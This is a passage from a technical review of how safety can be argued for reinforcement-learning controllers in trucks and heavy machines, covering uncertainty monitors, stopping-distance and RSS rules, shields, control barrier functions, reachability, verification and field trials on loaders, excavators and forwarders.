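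The network's own confidence was worse than guessing at warning of missed objects, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where the network also assigns high confidence to some other object. Their best monitor tracked activity inside the network over four consecutive moments and reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the moments with a miss, it raised false alarms in 75.9% of the moments without one. When set to catch only half, it still raised false alarms in 23.9%. They present the monitor as an additional signal that adds little overhead, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

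As an alternative, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes checking the objects a camera system finds against those LiDAR finds. This can reveal a car that only one of them missed, but not one that both missed, for example in thick fog.

### Thirty-six alarms an hour

An agent that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If 1% of ordinary decisions exceed the threshold, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or 360 in a ten-hour shift. Researchers use such thresholds; *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, sets one at the 99th percentile of familiar data. If the threshold carried over to new data as badly as in the *Self-Poisoning* study, the agent would raise 70 false alarms an hour.

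Real emergencies are rare, so nearly all alarms would be false. If a truck needed its backup policy once every 100 hours and the estimate never missed such a case, 36 false alarms an hour would mean 3,600 false alarms for every real one.

Braking hard at every alarm would itself be dangerous. When a loaded truck brakes hard at 25 m/s, a driver behind who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 37.5 metres. At a one-second following distance, the gap is 25 metres. Repeated stops can also cause brake fade.

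The requirement for a bus with standing passengers is stricter still. Knight and colleagues allow one false activation per 600,000 km. At an average of 20 km/h, a bus takes 30,000 hours to cover that distance, and its agent would make 108 million decisions in that time. The strictest threshold that Grewal and colleagues tried was meant to give one false alarm in 100,000 periods of one to three seconds. With one-second periods, it would give about a thousand false activations over the same distance.

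### Milder responses and other uses

The truck could respond to an alarm by slowing down first instead of making a hard stop. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², going from 25 to 20 m/s cuts the braking distance from 78 to 50 metres. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses ensemble uncertainty to continuously adjust how strictly a driving controller keeps to its constraints, which avoids a single threshold. Milder responses make false alarms less disruptive, but if each of 36 alarms an hour slowed the truck for ten seconds, it would still spend a tenth of its time driving below normal speed.

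Engineers can also require several exceedances in a row before raising an alarm. If exceedances were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once every 280 hours at a 1% rate. In practice they come in clusters, because an odd but harmless object stays in view. Suppose each exceedance has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The truck then has 7.2 clusters an hour, and 4.6 of them last for at least three decisions. Requiring three in a row still removes most of the alarms, but assuming independence underestimates how many remain by a factor of more than a thousand.

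While it waits for two extra decisions at 25 m/s, the truck also travels 50 metres. That leaves enough room if it sees the stopped car at 200 metres, but not at 120. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector that accumulates evidence over time. Its false-alarm rate stayed stable, with delays of 8.2 to 12.4 steps. At the same speed, a truck would travel 205 to 310 metres during that delay if the detector ran at one step a second, and no more than 31 metres if it ran at ten.

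False alarms matter much less when engineers use uncertainty estimates to choose training data. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewarded half of the simulated vehicles for making their neighbours more uncertain, to give those neighbours more practice in difficult traffic. Vehicles in the most uncertain tenth failed in 14.96% of cases, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. An alarm covering the most uncertain tenth would be false about 85% of the time, but those cases are still a very good source of training examples.

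The resulting policy also did better on a different set of traffic recordings. By Marvi and colleagues' scoring, it completed 99.12% of trips without a collision, compared with 97.97% after ordinary training. But on the original type of data, its collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%, although more vehicles reached their goals.

### What engineers would have to measure

An uncertainty estimate can count as safety evidence only if engineers test the agent, the threshold and the response to an alarm together, on new data. For each type of hazard in the operational design domain, they need to measure how often the alarm comes early enough for the vehicle to stop with its worst-case load. To show a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence, they need 59 independent cases without a miss. With 20 cases, the number per fault in LunarLander, detecting every one shows only that the rate is above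 86%, at the same confidence.

Comparative tests would have to count false alarms per hour on ordinary routes, not as a share of test cases. Showing a rate below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm. The tests also need to sample decisions that the estimate rated as certain and restart the simulator from them to find out how many led to a crash. Misses by the perception system need to be counted separately, with the real sensors.

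Running the same simulated traffic with the alarm switched on and off would give the most direct evidence. The count of collisions and passenger falls should include those caused by needless braking, so the simulated drivers behind the truck must react realistically. Engineers would have to repeat the measurements after retraining the agent, replacing a sensor or moving to another site.

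## Mathematical guarantees and runtime safety checks

Engineers can prove that a runtime safety check will leave a truck enough room to stop, whatever action the trained agent proposes. Such a proof can cover every speed and distance, whereas tests of an uncertainty estimate can only sample situations. Nobody can yet prove the broader claim that the agent will choose well in all traffic, partly because no mathematical description of all traffic exists.

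### A stopping rule and its assumptions

The simplest check compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance the truck needs to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. If full braking starts while the gap is still larger than d, the truck stops short of a stationary obstacle. The agent's network does not appear in the formula, so the result holds for any agent, good or bad. For a truck at 25 m/s with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the distances are:

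| Road | Deceleration | Delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 78 m | 91 m |
| Slippery, level | 2 m/s² | 12.5 m | 156 m | 169 m |
| Slippery, 6% descent | 1.4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 221 m | 234 m |

On the descent, gravity cancels about 0.6 m/s² of the braking. With a sensor range of 200 metres, the truck would hit a stationary car at about 35 km/h even if it reacted the moment the car came into range. Slowing to 23 m/s beforehand would reduce the stopping distance to 199 metres. The check therefore has to limit the truck's speed before any obstacle is visible.

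The formula holds in all three rows, but a truck that uses the first row's deceleration on the third row's road has no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on load and sensing. If the brakes are already at maximum force, a truck 25% heavier than assumed slows at 3.2 m/s² instead of 4 and needs 110 metres to stop. If the sensors recognise a car only at 80 metres, the truck cannot stop for it even on a dry, level road. The half-second delay is realistic only if the interface discards old measurements, for instance by checking timestamps. A safety case needs separate evidence for each of these assumptions. A mine operator can help make them true by setting speed limits on ramps and maintaining the road surface.

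### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most obstacles on a motorway are moving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, extends the stopping rule to them. The overview *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each rule has a condition, such as a minimum distance, and a "proper response" for when the condition no longer holds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, describes the result as an envelope. At a safe distance, a car may accelerate or brake within its physical limits, so an agent could drive freely inside the envelope. When the distance is unsafe, the car must begin the proper response within a set time.

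*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead as

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max}}$$

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles and ρ is the response time. The formula describes a worst case, which *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) puts into words: the rear vehicle accelerates as hard as it can (a_acc) during its response time and then brakes at its minimum rate (a_min), while the front vehicle brakes at its maximum rate (a_max). If the front vehicle is stationary, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the stopping rule with some acceleration during the delay.

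The table applies the formula to a car or truck following another car, both at 25 m/s. The values are plausible assumptions, not measurements, and include a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² for the following car and 1.5 m/s² for the truck.

| Following vehicle | Response time | Its braking | Braking of car ahead | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32 m |
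| Truck | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 57 m |
| Truck, slower response | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 93 m |
| Truck, slippery road | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 100 m |
| Truck, faded brakes | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 139 m |

Faded brakes are worse than a slippery road because the car ahead can still brake normally. The check should not wait for an agent that decides once a second, because the extra second adds 36 metres (third row). Response time also matters if the driving computer is outside the vehicle. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) addresses this case.

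For a bus, the difficult parameter is the minimum braking rate, which the 2022 overview defines as the hardest *comfortable* braking. For example, a bus with a half-second response time that can accelerate at 1 m/s² might follow a car, with both travelling at 50 km/h. The minimum distance between them is 21 metres if the bus may brake at 4 m/s², but 64 metres if standing passengers limit it to 1.5 m/s². In a city, other drivers would often move into a 64-metre gap.

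RSS also describes a vehicle's sideways position by its distance from the centre of the road. That is not enough for a truck with a trailer, so engineers would have to apply the sideways rule to the whole swept path.

The rules aim to prevent a vehicle from causing a crash, but it can still be involved in one. If a car cuts in ten metres ahead of a truck and brakes hard, the truck may hit it without breaking any rule. Because the people in the car would suffer most of the harm, a safety case for a heavy truck should count these collisions too.

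### Shields that remove unsafe actions

A *shield* restricts the choices of an agent that picks from a list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The lane-change filter that Pathare and colleagues used in 2026 is like the first version, although they did not derive it from a proof.

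To build a shield, engineers divide possible situations into a finite number of states and mark every collision state as unsafe. A program then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, assuming the worst behaviour from other traffic. It repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. From any unmarked state, at least one action is certain to lead to another unmarked state, so the vehicle can avoid collisions forever regardless of what its environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines safety this way.

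Suppose a truck is approaching a stationary car at 20 m/s. Once a second, its controller chooses either to hold speed or to brake at 4 m/s² without delay. Braking to a stop takes 50 metres, and holding speed for one more second covers another 20. The shield therefore removes the option to hold speed when the gap is less than 70 metres.

A shield's guarantee is only as good as the rule that engineers give it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that enforces a distance of 20 metres for a simulated car on a highway. Under the RSS formula, 20 metres is enough for a truck with the values in the table's second row only up to about 13 m/s (47 km/h). Computing the shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, depending on the scenario. Dividing traffic into finer states or adding vehicles makes the calculation grow quickly.

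Some published shields use simpler rules that give weaker guarantees. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), the shield permits a lane change only if the time to collision is at least two seconds. Collision rates fell below 0.001, but vehicles abandoned the manoeuvres that would otherwise have ended in collisions. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it is infinite for two vehicles at the same speed, however close they are. A shield that relies on predictions of other drivers' behaviour can also fail when those predictions are wrong. The agent in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) used a shield of this type and still had 2 collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic.

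### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* suits continuous commands such as acceleration. It is a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. A filter accepts a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

With κ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre a second. The truck must approach the limit more and more slowly, so the margin never becomes negative. If the agent's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it. The filter needs little computation, but engineers must first find a suitable h.

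Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*, simulated rows of 40-tonne trucks with such a filter. The trucks follow conventional controllers, not learned ones, but the filter would work the same way with an agent. The margin behind the truck in front is

$$h = s - s_0 - \tau_{min}v - \frac{(\max\{0,\,v-v_{lead}\})^2}{2b}$$

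where s is the gap, s₀ is 5 metres, τ_min is 0.6 seconds and b is a guaranteed braking rate of 5 m/s². At 25 m/s with a 30-metre gap and no difference in speed, the margin is 10 metres. Because the brakes respond with a lag of 0.4 seconds, the filter uses a version of the condition that also includes the margin's second derivative.

In a simulated emergency, the first of four trucks braked hard from 25 m/s. No trucks collided, and the smallest margin h with the main controller was 0.01 metres, which means a gap of more than 5 metres because h already subtracts at least that much. In another simulation, eight trucks used a simpler spacing controller, and the first one sped up from 18 to 25 m/s. Oscillations grew along the row until, from the seventh truck onwards, the trucks could not maintain the margin within their speed limits of 0 to 30 m/s and collided, even though the filter was active.

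The condition protects a truck only if some available command can satisfy it. Suppose a truck at 25 m/s is already braking at its limit of 5 m/s², 32 metres behind a truck travelling at 15 m/s. The formula gives a positive margin of 2 metres. If the front truck now brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 10 metres a second. After three seconds the front truck has stopped, and the rear truck is 2 metres away and still moving at 10 m/s. An assessor therefore has to check both the formula and whether the brakes can satisfy the condition from every state with a positive margin.

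Low friction causes a similar problem. A truck approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s has a calculated margin of 67.5 metres when the gap is 150 metres, but if the road allows braking at only 2 m/s², the truck needs about 166 metres to stop. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) addresses this for heavy off-road vehicles with several axles. Its filter does not need an exact friction estimate. It compares a simple vehicle model with the measured rotation, sideways acceleration and slip, and becomes more cautious when they differ.

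The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Liao and Yang limit the probability of a violation to about 2% per control step. Their controller takes 20 steps a second, so violations at that rate would occur every 2.5 seconds on average. They found none in their simulations, but that result applies only to the simulated conditions and is not part of the proof.

### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates which states a vehicle can get into, or which states it can no longer escape from. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a common form, assigns each state x the value

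$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min_{t\ge 0} g(x(t))$$

where g is the current safety margin, such as the gap to an obstacle. V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the vehicle responds as well as possible (u) to the worst disturbances (d). For a truck approaching a stationary car, it is essentially the gap minus the stopping distance. At 200 metres and 25 m/s, V is about 109 metres on the dry, level road and −34 metres on the slippery descent.

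A filter can let the agent act while V is positive and take over when V reaches zero. This is the least restrictive check possible, but calculating V takes a lot of computation. Standard methods calculate it on a grid, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with only gap and speed needs 10,000 values, while a truck and trailer described by two position coordinates, heading, speed, yaw rate and hitch angle needs a trillion.

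A neural network can approximate V instead. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), a small-scale racing car crashed in all 30 runs without a filter of this kind and in none of the 30 runs with one. By the same calculation as for the junction tests, no crashes in 30 runs is compatible with a crash rate of up to 9.5%.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a test of a safety filter on a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to steer out of a permitted corridor, and the filter often reversed the driver's steering near the corridor's edge. All sessions were on dry pavement. A filter for a truck would also need a model of the trailer, and a sudden steering reversal might make the trailer swing.

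Engineers can avoid much of the work by proving less. *Spatiotemporal Tube-Based Safety-Certificate for Autonomous Navigation of Articulated Vehicles* (Faruqui, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate before a journey whether a truck's trailers will stay within the road. The method encloses the truck in an ellipse, works out where each hitch could place the next trailer, and encloses those positions in a larger ellipse. The certificate is half the road's narrowest width, minus the sideways offset between the truck and the last trailer, minus the last ellipse's largest radius. The truck and its trailers pass if the result is zero or more.

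Three of seven simulated combinations passed. Those three had corridors at least 15 metres wide, while the four that failed had corridors of 6.7 to 11.1 metres. The vehicles were only 2.5 to 2.8 metres wide, but the formula subtracts the ellipse's largest radius in any direction, which is over five metres for trailers more than ten metres long. On a straight road the trailer's length lies along the road, not across it, so the certificate rejects many routes that a truck could drive safely. The method also assumes little tyre slip and leaves out obstacles. The calculation took about 0.5 seconds for two trailers and 1.15 seconds for five.

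### Switching to a verified controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The architecture does not correct individual commands. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning for the high-performance controller. Engineers then have to verify only the safe controller and the monitor.

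The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. For a truck travelling at 25 m/s on a dry, level road, the monitor must allow for the agent accelerating at 1.5 m/s² until the next check. The safe controller then needs half a second before the brakes take effect, and slows the truck at 4 m/s². The monitor must therefore switch at a gap of 127 metres if it checks once a second, or 94 metres if it checks ten times a second.

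The proof fails if both controllers rely on the same faulty input. If the sensors miss a car, for instance, the monitor leaves the agent in control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components can share faults and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. It also aims to reduce unnecessary switches between controllers. The safe controller must also handle every state in which it takes over, including in the middle of a junction.

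### What verification tools can prove about a network

Verification tools can prove sufficiently narrow claims about the agent's network itself. Given a range of inputs and a required property of the output, a tool either proves that the property holds throughout the range or finds a counterexample, if it finishes in time. Many tools calculate the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, 2x − y) must output a value between 1 and 4. If the final ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines these two steps.

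The organisers of VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, still call such verification an open problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The time limits for all the questions in one benchmark may total at most six hours. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for all slight changes to one picture. Whether a camera-based driving model recognises every cyclist is a very different question, because nobody can express "every cyclist" as a range of pixel values.

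The truck agents are easier to verify because their networks are small and their inputs are positions and speeds. An engineer could check whether "brake hard" always has a higher value than "hold speed" when a stationary car is 100 to 150 metres ahead. The other traffic makes this difficult, because describing 25 cars with four numbers each takes 100 inputs, and halving every input's range once produces about 10³⁰ combinations. Verification tools avoid most of these splits, but proving the property for a few fixed traffic patterns is much more realistic than proving it for all of them.

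A new version of the competition's standard format can describe questions about several networks at once, including nonlinear ones. In principle, an engineer could use it to ask whether the disagreement among the ten networks exceeds its threshold for every position of an oncoming car in a given range. The truck experiments tested this only on examples. A proof would be much stronger evidence, though no entry in the competition is known to have attempted one.

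*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) shows how to connect proofs about a neural network's decisions to proofs about the vehicle's motion. This connection is needed because proving one decision correct does not prove that the truck will stop. Engineers first use KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving systems, to establish which control actions keep a modelled car safe. They can then check the network's actions against this condition while the car drives, or prove in advance that the network always satisfies it. A car whose network has been proved in advance needs no monitor for that property, but it must still behave like the model for the proof to apply.

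Another gap is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues found that counterexamples very close to a limit can be valid or invalid depending on how the calculation is done, so they fixed the software version for the competition. A manufacturer would similarly need to verify the network as it runs on the truck's computer, with a margin for rounding.

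### Is learning still worthwhile?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety check need not slow down training or limit the agent's final performance, although many researchers expect it to do both. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An agent that trains with this filter can reach exactly the outcomes that safe actions can produce, so the best policy it can learn achieves as much reward as the best safe policy without a filter. In simulated tests, agents with filters broke no safety rules during training and performed as well as or better than agents without them.

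A perfect filter would require knowing exactly which states are safe, so a truck's filter will be imperfect. If it always assumes a slippery road, it requires 169 metres on a dry road where 91 would be enough, and learning cannot recover the lost time. The theorem also assumes that the environment does not change and that every trip starts in a safe state. The agent may keep proposing dangerous actions because the filter prevents it from experiencing their consequences during training. A safety case therefore cannot treat the agent and the filter as two independent protections, and good driving with the filter does not justify removing it.

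*Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (Alan, He and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an efficient controller under such a check on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck applied the lower of the accelerations commanded by the efficient controller and a safe controller. On a test track, it used 18% less energy than with the safe controller alone and never reached the vehicle in front. On a motorway, the saving was 4.3%. The efficient controller did not use learning, but the same scheme could limit a learning agent's acceleration commands. It would not work for steering, where the lower command is not always the safer one.

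The motorway figure is uncertain. The efficient controller saved only 3.6% when it drove without the safe one, so traffic or measurement error probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, the efficient controller drove for most of the motorway run, and the safe controller took over at only three places. In traffic like that, a good agent has many opportunities to save energy and time. In dense traffic, a check may intervene so often that it effectively drives the truck. A manufacturer would have to count the interventions on the intended route to find out.

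## Trials on real heavy machines

The full-size truck that Alan and colleagues tested had conventional controllers. Few published trials have used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a full-size heavy machine, and most of those involve digging, lifting or balancing rather than driving in traffic. These trials are useful to a truck manufacturer mainly because they reveal errors that do not appear in simulation.

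In the newest trial, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues made a loader balance and drive on its two front wheels (*Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, 2026). Selim, Cipriani and Johansson tested a learned planner on a truck (*Beyond Policy Support*, 2026). Canales, Nan and colleagues had a controller learn on a real excavator (*Precision at Speed*, 2026). In an older trial, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues used a forwarder, which carries logs out of forests (*Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

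| Trial | Machine | Policy's commands | Training | Results | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorentz and colleagues | Skid-steer loader, 5 t | Drive forwards or backwards | Simulation | 34 of 37 swing-ups succeeded | Bar against tipping over backwards, wheels on the bucket, switch for autonomous mode |
| Selim and colleagues | Full-scale truck | Path for the next 3.2 s | Recorded driving | Overtaking, following and curves; no counts | None described |
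| Canales and colleagues | Excavator, 11.5 t | Valve currents for four arm joints | On the machine | Mean path error under 1 cm after 40 minutes in all three runs | Weaker commands at first, no movement past joint limits |
| Wiberg and colleagues | Forwarder, 17 t empty, 31 t full | Throttle, steering, six suspension arms | Simulation | One policy reached 3 of 3 targets on flat ground | Half the suspension range, 30% of arm speed |

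Most of this learning happens at the operational level, where the truck research at Chalmers and Volvo uses conventional controllers. Of the four policies, only the truck's has to respond to other traffic.

### A loader on two wheels

The loader rocks backwards and forwards at full speed until it tips up onto its front wheels, where a second policy catches and balances it. Both policies receive the machine's pitch, its wheel speed and their own recent commands, but not the angle of the loader's arm. In training, that angle varied between 29° and 31°. On the real machine, Lorentz and colleagues tried three angles:

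| Arm angle | Successful swing-ups |
|---|---|
| 28° | 11 of 11 |
| 31° | 12 of 12 |
| 34° | 11 of 14 |

In all three failures, the loader tipped too far and landed on its bucket. Lorentz and colleagues attribute this to the raised arm, which increases the machine's inertia and makes it harder to slow down. All three failures occurred in the 14 runs at 34°. If the angle made no difference, the chance of this would be about 5%, so the explanation is plausible but rests on little data.

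The policy tolerated an arm-angle error of one degree outside its training range but sometimes failed at three degrees. It handled rough ground much better, balancing while it drove over 75 cm bumps that a conventional controller could not cross, even though it had trained only on flat terrain. It would have been hard to predict which of these changes would cause trouble. A truck whose agent has no input for mass has a similar problem, but a load can change the truck's weight far more than a three-degree error changes the loader's balance.

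### A truck on snow

Selim and colleagues at the truck manufacturer TRATON and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries an action during training. They trained the agent on about 741,000 short driving segments from nuPlan, a public dataset recorded by cars in cities.

Offline learning tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in the recordings, because nothing corrects the estimate. Selim and colleagues reduce this error by training five value networks and subtracting the standard deviation of their estimates from the mean. Disagreement between the networks therefore makes the policy more cautious during training, whereas the motorway agent uses disagreement to reject actions while driving.

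They also penalise manoeuvres that are common in themselves but do not fit what other vehicles did. For instance, moving into a gap is ordinary unless the car alongside is moving into the same gap. On difficult simulated tests with reactive traffic, this penalty raised the score from 70.1 to 72.9 out of 100.

The truck then drove on a snow-covered test track, where it followed and overtook other vehicles and drove round curves alone. Selim and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and do not report how many runs, failures or safety-driver interventions there were. The trial shows that the planner can run on a real truck with real sensors, but it provides no success rate for a safety case.

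Track tests should also cover steering around an obstruction, the planner's weakest result in simulation. It scored 51.8 in those scenarios, compared with 73.0 for the best competing planner. Its plans are also short for a heavy vehicle. At 50 km/h, a truck that can brake at only 2 m/s² on snow needs seven seconds to stop, more than twice the 3.2 seconds that each plan covers. The value networks account for what happens after those 3.2 seconds, but they were trained on cars.

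### How simulation and reality diverge

Hydraulic machines respond to commands after a variable delay. On the forwarder, Wiberg and colleagues measured delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle, 0.2 to 0.5 for the steering and 0.1 to 0.2 for the suspension. A policy that acts ten times a second may issue seven throttle commands before the first one has any effect. A policy trained without such delays will react to the lack of response by issuing stronger commands.

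Their comparison of four policies shows that simulated scores can mislead developers who are choosing a policy. Policy A, which was trained without delays or a penalty for abrupt commands, scored best in simulation, even when the researchers added delays and sensor noise to the test. On the real forwarder, its performance dropped sharply. It switched the throttle between extremes, and the researchers could hear that the hydraulic motors had difficulty building up and releasing pressure.

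Policy B was trained with a penalty for abrupt commands and reached one of three targets on flat ground. Policies C₁ and C₂ were trained with the same penalty plus delays and noise, and reached two and three targets respectively. The samples are tiny, and a positioning error spoiled two of policy A's three runs, but the difference in smoothness was clearly visible.

The simulated forwarder had rigid wheels, whereas real tyres flex and absorb shocks, so the simulated loads on the suspension fluctuated too much. This error may have helped by training the policies to handle noisy readings. When policy C₂ drove the real forwarder over a ramp under the left wheels, it limited the vehicle's roll to 6°, compared with about 14° with the suspension locked. With the ramp under the right wheels, the forwarder got stuck on its chassis. Wiberg and colleagues point out that the limited suspension range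 left little margin, so a safeguard against overturning probably contributed to the failure.

Load can change a machine's behaviour even more. A full load of 14 tonnes increases the forwarder's mass by more than 80%. The researchers noticed that the rear suspension arms extended faster than the front ones, partly because the machine is front-heavy when its load bed is empty. A simulator tuned to the empty machine would need new measurements for a full load.

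Soil is harder to simulate than any part of the machine because every pile is different. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports trials of a simulation-trained policy on a Mustang 2040 loader. The policy loaded wet sand and stone in every run, but the bucket did not fill to the same level as in simulation, possibly because the real piles were irregular. In *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing* (2026), a policy for a hydraulic crane had a small stability advantage in simulation. On the real crane, it scored below both an imitation-trained policy and a simple geometric rule on every pile shape, by a margin similar to its advantage in simulation.

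### Learned actuator models and randomised simulation

Engineers can replace the least accurate part of a simulator with a network trained on measurements. Lorentz and colleagues drove the loader back and forth for an hour and a half and recorded the commands and wheel speeds. They trained a small network to predict the wheel speed 0.02 seconds ahead from the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and wheel speeds. The history is necessary because a hydraulic drive's response depends on what it was already doing. In the simulator, the policy's commands go to this network, and a conventional controller turns the predicted speed into torque at the wheels.

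*Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a similar model for a Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine, and tested it by sending the same sequence of commands to the machine and the simulator and comparing their movements. Errors added up over time but stayed reasonably small in total. The policy then ran on the machine without modification.

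A truck would need a more complicated model. The loader's wheels turned at almost the same speed for a given command whether they were on the ground or in the air, so its network did not need the machine's weight as an input. A truck's response to the throttle and brakes depends on its load, the gradient and the temperature of the brakes, and a network without these inputs would learn the average response across the trips in its data.

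*Domain randomisation* deals with the errors that remain. At the start of each training episode, the simulator changes uncertain properties within a chosen range. For the loader, these were the arm's position, the centre of mass and the inertia. The simulator also applied random pushes during the episode. The policy must therefore work across the whole range. A wider range makes the policy more robust, but it may drive less well in any particular condition. A range that is too narrow leaves out cases like the arm at 34°.

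The trials gave different results on which remedy matters most. Lorentz and colleagues found that controllers trained without sensor noise were unreliable on the real loader. Wiberg and colleagues found that delays had the largest effect and noise had little, perhaps because their simulated force readings were already noisy. A manufacturer would have to test its own vehicle to find out which remedy matters most for it.

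### Learning without a simulator

Canales and colleagues avoided the gap between simulation and reality by training from scratch on a real excavator. For two minutes, the arm moved under random, smoothly varying commands while five networks learned to predict its motion. Then a planner compared 3,000 possible command sequences 25 times a second and carried out the start of the best one. The networks were retrained after each round of ten movements. The planner could use only half of full command strength at first, and the limit rose by a tenth of full strength after each round.

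After 20 minutes, the mean distance from the intended path was between 0.9 and 1.4 cm, depending on the reward. After 40 minutes it was below 1 cm with all three rewards, but the largest errors were still 4.4 to 5.5 cm. For someone standing near the arm, the largest error matters more than the mean. Each reward had only one training run, so the results do not show how much the errors would vary between runs.

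The experiment includes a clear example of how a reward can encourage unsafe shortcuts. If c is the error and Δφ the progress along the path, an obvious reward is −c² + ρΔφ, where ρ sets the value of progress. As Canales and colleagues raised ρ, the arm moved faster but cut corners. They then made the bonus depend on accuracy:

$$r = -c^2 + \rho\,\Delta\varphi\,e^{-c^2/\sigma^2}$$

With σ at 0.05, an error of 0.05 reduces the bonus to 37% of its full value, and an error of 0.1 reduces it to 2%. The arm then reached a similar speed while staying close to the path.

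This way of learning suits an arm moving through empty space, where early mistakes do little harm, but a truck's mistakes can be dangerous from the start. In *Longitudinal Deep Truck* (2021), an agent learning to control a simulated truck's engine and brakes crashed while trying out actions. The excavator did not dig, and Canales and colleagues leave contact with soil and varying loads to future work. Their planner uses only the average of the five networks. They call it "an open question" whether disagreement between the networks could reveal unfamiliar conditions on a real machine.

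Other trials give the learned policy a narrower job. The policy in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) chooses four numbers that describe a digging movement, and a fixed program turns them into a path for the bucket. In *Large Scale Robotic Material Handling* (2025), Spinelli, Zhai and colleagues used one learned module to choose where a 40-tonne material handler should grab a pile and another to follow the planned path. The machine managed piles and loaded trucks, and the researchers compared it with human operators. An assessor can at least check a chosen grab point against a map of the site before the arm moves.

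### One hundred cars in Nashville

The largest public-road trial of this kind used 100 cars. The CIRCLES research consortium drove them on Interstate 24 (I-24) in Nashville in November 2022 to smooth stop-and-go traffic.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the trial as the largest field test of its type up to 2023. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers drove the cars, using Level 2 automation, during five morning rush hours.

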